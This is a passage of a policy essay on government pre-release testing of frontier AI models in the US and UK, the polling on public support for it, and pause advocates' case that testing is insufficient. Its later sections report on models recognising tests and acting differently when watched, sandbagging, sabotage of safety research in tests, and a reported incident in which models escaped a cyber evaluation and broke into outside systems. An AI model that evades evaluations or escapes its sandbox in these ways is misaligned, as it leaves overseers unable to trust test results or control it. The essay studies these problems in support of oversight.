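Later in June, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give the model at first only to a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the American government had asked one of the country's AI companies to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was complying, but that this was "not our preferred long term model". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the talks said that officials had stepped in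 because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that OpenAI had been working with them since before Anthropic's suspension.

In this case OpenAI delayed a wider launch while officials examined the model. No law required the delay. CAISI's agreements let a company launch whenever it likes, and Trump had ruled out preclearance in the executive order. OpenAI waited because the White House asked it to, within weeks of the government shutting down a competitor's best products at 90 minutes' notice, so it is hard to call the delay voluntary.

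This kind of power is unpredictable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a published standard to meet, so neither could have prepared by making specific safety improvements to its model. A different administration, or the same one at another time, could have allowed the release of all three models, because nothing requires American officials to act on a bad result.

### Britain's missing law

UK AISI cannot compel access, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September that access was temporarily interrupted. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced a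 question in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The cause was probably the White House's request that month to hold new models back from British testers.

Labour, the governing party, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election but never passed the law. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the pledge was sensible when Labour made it, though it relied on guesses about what AI might one day do, and that Mythos has since removed the need to guess.

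Ministers did not formally abandon the idea. In July Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* that ministers were preparing new AI safety measures.

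Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps in British law and policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Several concern the power to stop a release. The government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt deployment. There is no independent check on companies' safety claims, and developers are not required to produce evidence of safety before a launch. The government has also never defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

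The power to halt a release depends on the last of these, which is easy to overlook. Like the Commerce Department in June, a minister with a veto but no definition of unacceptable risk could act against any model without being able to say what changes would make it acceptable.

The other gaps have less to do with testing. The committee wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, along with compulsory incident reporting, clearer liability and protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted controls on internal use. The case for those controls had grown in July, after an incident that a government veto over releases would not have prevented. According to eWeek, OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber evaluation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

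The MPs praised UK AISI's work but wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, the disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A veto matters only when testers and a company disagree, since the company will presumably hold back a model that both consider too dangerous, and there is no need to hold back a model that both consider safe.

Even a law that only guaranteed the government early access to models would need careful drafting. eWeek asks what a developer would have to submit. A company could pass a test on a bare model while selling the same model with web access, passwords and permission to run programs.

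On 29 November, UK AISI's directors sent a warning to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this appeared to be speeding up development, and that how far it would go was highly uncertain.

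The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Though "highly uncertain", they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter is published advice from the people best placed to give it, but it concerns the direction of the whole field, not any one model. It does not stop a developer from launching its next product on schedule. Burnham responded by calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and by setting out principles for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. One of the principles is independent verification of AI development.

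### The business secretary's objection

The argument over a law intensified on the first weekend of December. On the Saturday, Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli wanted this evaluation to become an established requirement, like safety assessment for aircraft and medicines, and to cover models whose weights anyone can download. Metreweli also compared the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI each year with UK AISI's £80 million.

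On the Sunday, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law in a BBC interview. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) gives his main reason as the risk that Britain could lose access to powerful new models if it legislated to slow AI development. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that losing this access "would be counterproductive". Business Quarter adds that Britain needs the models to deal with the risks they create. Reynolds also argued that no single country could legislate for the best models, because they come first from the United States and later from China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

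Byrne's committee accepted that most of the leading developers are based in America and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British veto could keep a model out of Britain, but a hacker abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, whose defenders would not have it.

But Reynolds's objection applies much better to a law meant to slow AI development than to a law on testing. A duty to show a model to UK AISI before selling it in Britain would not slow development in California. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already let the institute test their models, so obeying would require little change, and they seem unlikely to give up their British customers to avoid it. The threat to leave is more believable if the government can veto a release, because a company might prefer to launch late in Britain, or not at all, rather than risk a public refusal.

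Britain has also lost access without passing any law. The Commerce Department cut off British users in June, and in September the White House shut UK AISI out for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. A statute would have helped little either time, because the American government was blocking access, and a company given conflicting orders by London and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington. The case for a statute is instead that a developer might one day refuse British testers for its own reasons.

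The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models themselves, including by attacking their safeguards, to reduce any serious risks they find, and to report serious incidents. It does not require a government test before release. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these duties.

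European law therefore gives officials something close to a veto, though they would normally use it after a launch. The law is also some evidence against Reynolds. The Act had been law for about two years by June 2026, and The Irish Times noted that the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's newest models. The comparison is inexact because the EU's market is several times larger than Britain's and more expensive for a company to leave.

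Reynolds and Burnham would rather have an international agreement. Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with technical standards and independent verification, during Britain's G20 presidency, and has kept open the option of British measures before then. The G20 leaders will not meet until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports UK AISI findings that support his concern. The institute found that by February 2026 the length of cyber task that AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. At the February rate, that length would grow more than fourfold before the summit opens.

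## How broad the support is and how it is measured

Jonathan Reynolds and Liam Byrne disagree about whether Britain needs a new AI law, but both would probably tell a pollster that the government should test AI models before release. Reynolds's government funds UK AISI, and Byrne's committee praised its work. Much of the evidence for broad support fails to capture disagreements like theirs.

### Four positions behind one answer

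People who say yes to government testing may mean different things. Some tolerate the tests because they impose little burden or prevent something stricter. Others back them as a first step towards stronger controls. Some want them to be compulsory, and some think a tested model needs no further control. A person can hold more than one of these positions, for instance by wanting compulsory tests as a first step.

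Four people could all tell a pollster, for different reasons, that the government should test advanced AI models before release. One manages product launches at an AI company and would rather put up with a few tests than a licensing law. One campaigns for a halt to AI development and hopes testing will get ministers interested in the danger. One runs computer security at a hospital and wants the law to make every developer take part. The last is a retired teacher who has heard little about AI and assumes a model is safe once the government has tested it.

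A poll can find 100% support for testing even when respondents want different policies. A launch manager who supports testing might still lobby against a bill to make it compulsory. If ministers announced that voluntary testing had dealt with the problem, a teacher might be relieved and a campaigner alarmed. To distinguish these views, pollsters would have to ask whether developers should be able to refuse testing, what should happen after a bad result, and what else the government should do. Most surveys include at most one of these questions.

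### The expert survey of 2023

The earliest useful survey of experts dates from the spring of 2023, six months before Britain founded its institute. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what "AGI labs" (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta) should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The team invited 92 experts, and the 51 who replied rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

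Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that the companies should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them, and the same share agreed that the companies should commission outside audits before deployment. Nobody disagreed with the statement on risk assessment.

These experts agreed with almost every statement, though. On average, 85% agreed with a given statement, and fewer than 5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording had raised agreement. The statement on audits didn't specify how thorough an audit should be or what a company should do after a bad result. It also concerned audits commissioned by the company itself, rather than government tests.

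The two statements that gave a government a role before deployment scored lower. The idea that companies should notify "appropriate state actors" before deploying a powerful model averaged 0.9 among the experts, 46th out of 50. Registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.1. Notifying a government is a smaller demand on a company than handing over the model, so a group that strongly wanted government testing should have rated notification higher. Company employees rated it lowest, at 0.5, compared with 1.0 for people in civil society and 1.5 for academics, but the groups were small enough for chance to explain the gap. The low scores may also reflect doubt about which state body was meant, since no government had a testing institute at the time.

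The experts gave a score no higher, 1.0, to the statement that companies should treat internal deployment much like a public release, with a risk assessment beforehand.

The sample leaned towards the companies. Twenty-five respondents worked at one of them, and of the 33 who allowed the team to print their names, 11 were at Google DeepMind. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. The printed names include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The survey is good evidence of what people in and around the companies thought the companies should do in 2023. It provides little evidence about government testing and almost none about what pause advocates think of it.

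### Specialists in 2026

Later surveys of specialists have mostly asked about topics other than testing. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees about the risk of human extinction, the arrival of AGI and the best use of the field's resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them and reports no question about testing.

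The organisers also summarised the memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, and found broad agreement that current evaluation practices are "necessary but insufficient" and that voluntary commitments need stronger governance and independent oversight. This is the first-step position, held by people who work on the problem, but it comes from a summary of essays, with no count of how many attendees agreed. One reader objected that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. Another named MIRI and PauseAI among the groups that think differently, and guessed that the summit had covered the dissenters only moderately well.

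The closest thing to a survey of national-lead advocates comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with backing from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, 111 national security specialists answered between late April and mid-July 2026. The think tank's report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says they included former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Of the 42 who completed the section on cyber security, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cyber risks from AI.

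That is 39 people, and they were endorsing regulation in general. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a better sign of their views on testing. In it, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's head, Philip Reiner, report agreement among the respondents that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems. Respondents who see that as a gap presumably want it filled.

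However, many people work in national security without believing that America's lead in AI comes first, so it would be a mistake to treat these respondents as the national-lead camp. Asked how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep America ahead, 61% put the actual risk at or above their limit.

None of these surveys sorted people into the three camps. Schuett and colleagues compared respondents by employer, the summit organisers compared people who expected AGI sooner with those who expected it later, and the national security survey grouped respondents by expertise. A survey that first asked people what they wanted done about AI development, and then compared their views on testing, would show more about how support differs between the camps.

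### American voters

Pollsters have asked about testing more directly, especially in the spring and summer of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought the subject into the news. The most informative poll is from the AI Policy Institute, an American research and advocacy group, because it asked the same people many versions of the question and published the wording. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

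The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) told voters that the government was working with major companies to let its experts test advanced models for national security risks before release, which is roughly what CAISI does. Given one argument for this and one against, 59% supported it, 23% opposed it and 18% were unsure. When asked two questions later to choose between voluntary review, which companies could decline, and required review, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review.

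More people wanted compulsory review than had supported government testing in the first question, probably because of how the second question was worded. It mentioned no drawbacks and had no option for people who wanted no review at all, so some opponents probably picked the answer that sounded more responsible.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranges from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The institute fairly concludes that a majority supports oversight under every wording. But support was lowest on the question closest to the actual American arrangement, and highest on one that offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation.

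Other pollsters found even larger majorities with questions worded more favorably to testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, polled 750 Republican voters in May and found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, while 17% preferred companies to test voluntarily. The remaining 12% wanted release without any testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Also in May, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, polled 1,000 Americans through YouGov about the White House's plan to vet AI systems (*By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*). In June the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about independent review and a veto (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

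| Pollster | Sample | Proposal | For | Against or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Government testing with the companies' cooperation | 59% | 23% against, 18% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Required review, as opposed to voluntary | 65% | 22% for voluntary, 14% unsure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters | Independent testing required by law | 71% | 17% for voluntary, 12% for none |
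| Institute for Family Studies | 1,000 Americans | White House vetting of AI systems | 82% of voters | 4% against, 14% neutral |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% against |
| Verasight | Same | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | About 20% against |

Some of the largest majorities support testing by someone other than the government. Verasight asked about "independent, third-party review" and ARI about "independent security testing", and a private firm could do either. Similarly, in a national Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while 54% thought the government should write the rules. Verasight also gave people no way to say they were unsure, which raises measured support on a subject most of them have not followed closely.

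The 80% support in Verasight's survey is the best evidence that the public would accept a government veto over releases, but the question made it easy to say yes. It was about a system "found to pose a risk", without saying how large the risk was or how confident the testers were. Taken literally, a yes would let the government block every model, since none has flawless safeguards, and few respondents can have meant that. A harder question would describe a useful product, a disputed test result and a delay of several months.

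Party loyalty also matters a little. When the Institute for Family Studies presented vetting as a White House policy, 90% of Trump voters supported it, compared with 79% of Kamala Harris voters. When it asked about testing without mentioning the White House, the two groups supported it equally. The University of Maryland has the longest comparison over time. Overall support in its surveys was 81% in 2024 and barely changed in 2025, when 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the government to test AI programs before use. This suggests that public opinion depends little on recent events or on who is president.

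The public also wants tests for more things than the institutes cover. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 88% of voters wanted evaluations for national security and 87% wanted them for effects on children and families. Majorities favoured evaluation for each of 11 harms, including damage to mental health and loss of privacy. A respondent who supports "safety testing" out of concern about how chatbots affect teenagers is supporting a programme that the US federal government does not have.

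The AI Policy Institute's other questions suggest that voters do not divide into the same camps as specialists, and each camp could cite some of the results. Of the same 1,007 people, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is close to what pause advocates say. But 66% preferred regulatory guardrails to a ban on more powerful systems, while only 21% chose the ban. At least 48% of the sample must therefore have given both the 82% answer and the 66% answer. Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage mattered more to 71% than giving developers freedom to innovate.

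The institute asked people who chose the ban and people who chose guardrails the same questions about testing, so it could have compared their answers. Its report instead breaks the answers down by party, vote, age and gender. Voters aged 18 to 34 were the least likely to prefer required review, at 50%.

There are also ordinary reasons to be cautious about these polls. The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from web panels that people choose to join, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Both it and ARI campaign for the kind of policy they were polling on, which may explain their choice of questions, though it does not make the figures wrong. ARI, for instance, asked Republicans whether they sided with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", or with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who had promised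 to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent won by 71% to 12%, but almost anyone offering safety would have won.

All these samples are American, although the larger testing institute is British. The scheme respondents were asked about has also changed. The AI Policy Institute found that 64% supported and 17% opposed putting CAISI on a permanent legal footing, but the centre has since stopped publishing its reports. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text of its August framework either, so polls could not measure public support for its terms.

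### Letters, bills and the companies' conduct

Organisations commit themselves more firmly when they sign a joint statement. The broadest one on government testing is a letter that ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sent to the leaders of Congress on 21 October 2024 (ITI and ARI, 2024). More than 60 organisations signed it, asking Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law with a remit that included "pre-deployment testing".

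The signatories are an unusual mix. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, as did the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the data company Palantir and the National Retail Federation. On the safety side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Policy and the research nonprofit FAR AI signed. MIRI and PauseAI did not, but this is weak evidence of opposition because ITI and ARI may never have asked them.

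The coalition letter asked Congress to secure the future of a voluntary institute, but not to make companies take part. Such letters usually make the strongest request that every member can accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked for more when it wrote alone and did not need OpenAI and Meta to sign. Its *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* describes the letter it sent to the White House in May 2026, which called for mandatory testing of frontier models for cyber-attack and weapons risks, federal contracts that depend on passing security reviews, and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department.

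Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended, and the later bills are just as cautious. In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give CAISI a permanent place in law, to help develop "voluntary best practices" and assess AI systems from public information or whatever companies choose to provide. SIIA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the bill in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), partly as a way to keep America ahead in AI.

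Republican support in Congress has often rested on competition with China. Reports appeared in June that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking it to let the centre continue its work and, as far as possible, publish it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the chairman of the House science committee supported a separate bill to authorise CAISI and thought its funding should perhaps rise further than his colleagues were proposing. Neither Budd nor Babin asked for the government to have the power to stop releases.

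The companies have done little more than their voluntary agreements call for, and at times less. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. Given the White House's request to developers that month, this is poor evidence that Anthropic had stopped supporting testing, but it does show that a company can sincerely support testing and still decline to submit a model.

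### Where the three camps stand

The table below sorts this evidence, and the agreements and commitments of 2023 to 2026, by camp. "Documented" means members of the camp have taken the position publicly. "Inferred" means the position follows from other things they have said or done. "Unknown" means the evidence is not good enough for either label.

| Camp | Voluntary testing | Compulsory testing | Testing with a veto | Testing that covers internal use |
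|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocates | Unknown | Inferred: for | Inferred: for | Inferred: for |
| Conditional-scaling researchers | Documented: for | Inferred: for | Unknown | Inferred: mildly for |
| National-lead advocates | Documented: for | Inferred: split | Documented: against, on paper | Unknown |

Only voluntary testing has documented support, and only from two of the camps. That is the version that leaves the decision to the developer.

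The entries for pause advocates are based mainly on their general aims. People who want a general halt would presumably accept a power to block one release, and they worry about models inside companies as much as models on sale. The source on testing itself is Longterm Wiki's reference page *Pause AI*, which lists pre-deployment evaluations among PauseAI's core proposals but does not make clear who would run them. No survey has measured whether pause advocates welcome voluntary tests, tolerate them or see them as a distraction.

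The documented support among conditional-scaling researchers comes from Anthropic's and FAR AI's signatures on the 2024 letter and from the companies' agreements with the two institutes. A company's signature does not bind its researchers, who may want more than their employer does. The memos from the February summit point towards compulsory testing. The 2023 survey gives mild support for treating internal use like a release, though it concerned assessments by the companies themselves. The experts surveyed also gave 1.6 to the idea that a company should pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the survey did not ask whether a government should make that decision.

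Among those who want America to keep its lead in AI, the documented supporters of testing are Budd and Babin. The group appears to be divided over whether testing should be mandatory. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and Sacks among those who have argued that regulation could cost America its lead. But many of the national security specialists surveyed in 2026 wanted mandatory rules. Trump's June order ruled out preclearance, so he counts as "against, on paper", although the freeze on Anthropic's models that month was effectively a veto.

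### Doubters outside the camps

Some people object to any delay, whatever they think about safety. Sacks is the best known, though his remark about letting the private sector "cook" was about oversight in general. Some in the industry have warned that a government-designed test could slow development and help China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

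Swartz's own poll tested that argument on 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most still preferred stricter regulation when told that it might make America lose its lead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 23% opposed government testing after hearing that it could slow development and give the government too much influence over private companies. Democrats (28%) were more likely than Republicans (18%) to be opposed, which may have more to do with who runs the government than with a wish for faster releases.

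Other doubters accept testing but worry about how the government will do it. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argues in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* that federal capacity to evaluate AI is growing faster than the rules that govern it. That complaint has become more persuasive since June, as the testing has moved towards classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework.

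Check My Ads, a watchdog for online advertising, wrote to Senate majority leader John Thune to object to a draft federal law that would let CAISI write rules on audits but would also override state AI laws. The group called the audit rules a legitimate proposal that Congress should consider separately. It argued that the override would discourage states from enforcing their laws even where courts might reject it, because a state attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to fight the richest companies in the world for years.

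Most voters would probably take the group's side. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate it until Congress passes a federal law. A member of Congress could still cite the same poll's 64% support for CAISI in favour of the draft, which would count those voters as backing a trade that few of them wanted.

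## Why pause advocates call testing insufficient

Pollsters have not asked pause advocates about government testing, but several advocates have written about it. They argue that a test that finds nothing wrong does not show that a model is safe, and that some of the worst dangers arise during training and internal use, often before a government tester has seen the model. They also argue that nobody has agreed on what test result would halt a company's work, and that testing makes the race to build stronger AI look better supervised than it is.

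Different groups make different parts of the case that testing is insufficient. Researchers at MIRI have written the most about the limits of tests. The charge that testing gives false comfort comes mainly from Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). PauseAI presumably thinks tests are worth having, since it has protested because a company published too little about its tests.

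### What a clean result can prove

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out MIRI's argument that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks like that one, but a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, other tools or more time.

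Pause advocates' best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On CyberSecEval 2, a public set of hacking tests, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in how programs use memory. When Project Naptime's researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The first score had understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14.

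Better elicitation would not help with rare faults, which testers can miss because they run too few trials. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at random, on average once in every 10,000 uses. Testers who run 1,000 trials have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no dangerous answers. If customers then use the model ten million times, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that 1,000 trials miss it | Expected failures in ten million uses |
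|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 100 | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 1 use in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 use in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 use in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |

If a fault never appears in 1,000 trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about three uses in 1,000. Ten million uses could still produce up to about 30,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once, the tester would need about 30,000 trials.

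Running 30,000 trials is affordable for short questions but hardly for long agent tasks. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. For its trends report, UK AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. Ten runs have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100 runs.

These calculations assume that real use resembles the test. Criminals look for requests that make a model fail, so they could encounter failures much more often than a random sample would suggest. But most failures do little harm, and a one-in-10,000 failure matters much more in a model that can help someone make a pathogen than in one that can't.

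The best technical reply to the problem of rare faults is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team led by Anthropic researchers. They pointed out that a question that draws a dangerous answer 1% of the time will look harmless 99 times out of 100 if a tester asks it once, but a tester who measures the probability itself will see that it is not zero. The team measured this probability for every question in a small test and looked at how the highest values grew as they added questions.

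They found that if p is the probability that the most dangerous of n questions draws a dangerous answer, then −log p is roughly C × n^−k, where C and k are constants they estimated from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 questions draws a dangerous answer 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The formula then gives 10% for the worst of 10,000 and about 32% for the worst of 100,000. A tester could therefore predict a serious failure without having seen one.

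Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast the risk from larger ones, asking Anthropic's models about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including smaller tests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

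A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is far better than no forecast. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their failures. It therefore addresses the arithmetic above much better than it addresses Barnett and Thiergart's concern about abilities and situations that testers never thought to include.

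Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse. Attackers can use only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, so testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing them out. Testers have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safeguards. But they lose much of their advantage if the developer publishes the weights or a foreign government steals them, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could match the resources of a hostile state in any case.

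A model that acts on its own is harder to test, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out of it. Testers would then have to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no method for measuring these tendencies existed, even in theory. Testers have since built many tests of models' behaviour, but these tests have a further problem.

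### Models that notice the test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model acts as it would in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and UK AISI, checked whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

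Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three big American developers, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

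Asking models whether they are being tested measures what they can do when prompted, but a model might never consider the question on its own. Its written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has done so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that six models with public weights all had a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary chats. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests gave no sign that the model thought it was under test. On individual questions, the internal pattern barely helped predict what the model would write.

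The internal pattern may partly reflect the kind of question, since the tests came from well-known benchmarks and the ordinary chats from real users. Even so, testers who rely on reading a model's reasoning cannot assume it hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention one. Some models do mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which a frontier model said so often that it was being tested that an outside evaluator considered the results unreliable and declined to judge whether the model was misaligned.

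Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour:

- Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often when they gave it an opportunity, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.
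- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists several more studies, including one by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' awareness of a test from the inside and found that the effect on their behaviour differed in both size and direction from model to model.

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it knows someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Mythos 5 reasoned the second way in the July 2026 incident, although its targets were real.

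The problem would be worse if a model did badly on a hacking test on purpose, so that its developer took fewer precautions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Testers can respond by training the model on correct answers until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply the answers, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, who are outside the pause camp, reach a related conclusion in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025). They want testers to treat a model as a possible opponent with its own strategy.

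Testers can also make their tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The team mixed transcripts of ordinary tasks, run in their own test system, with records of their colleagues' real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the models could reliably tell the two apart. But when asked to try, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could still recognise the tests that mattered most, in which a model had a chance to sabotage safety research.

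More realistic tests help but have not solved the problem, which most undermines reassuring results. If a model sabotages research in a test, the testers learn something whatever the model believed at the time, but if it behaves well, they may learn only that it recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it.

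UK AISI would accept much of this argument, since it has always refused to call any model safe. It disagrees with MIRI mainly about what should happen while a model's safety is uncertain. The institute leaves the developer free to proceed, whereas MIRI's researchers think a clean test result should count for little and the developer should need a stronger reason to continue.

### Danger before release

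Pause advocates' second objection, shared by many people who do not want a pause, is that a model can cause harm before it is released. One of the clearest statements of this is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, an organisation that had itself been testing models before release. It compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars, which make sense because an unsold car does not endanger the public. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, and METR describes three ways this could happen.

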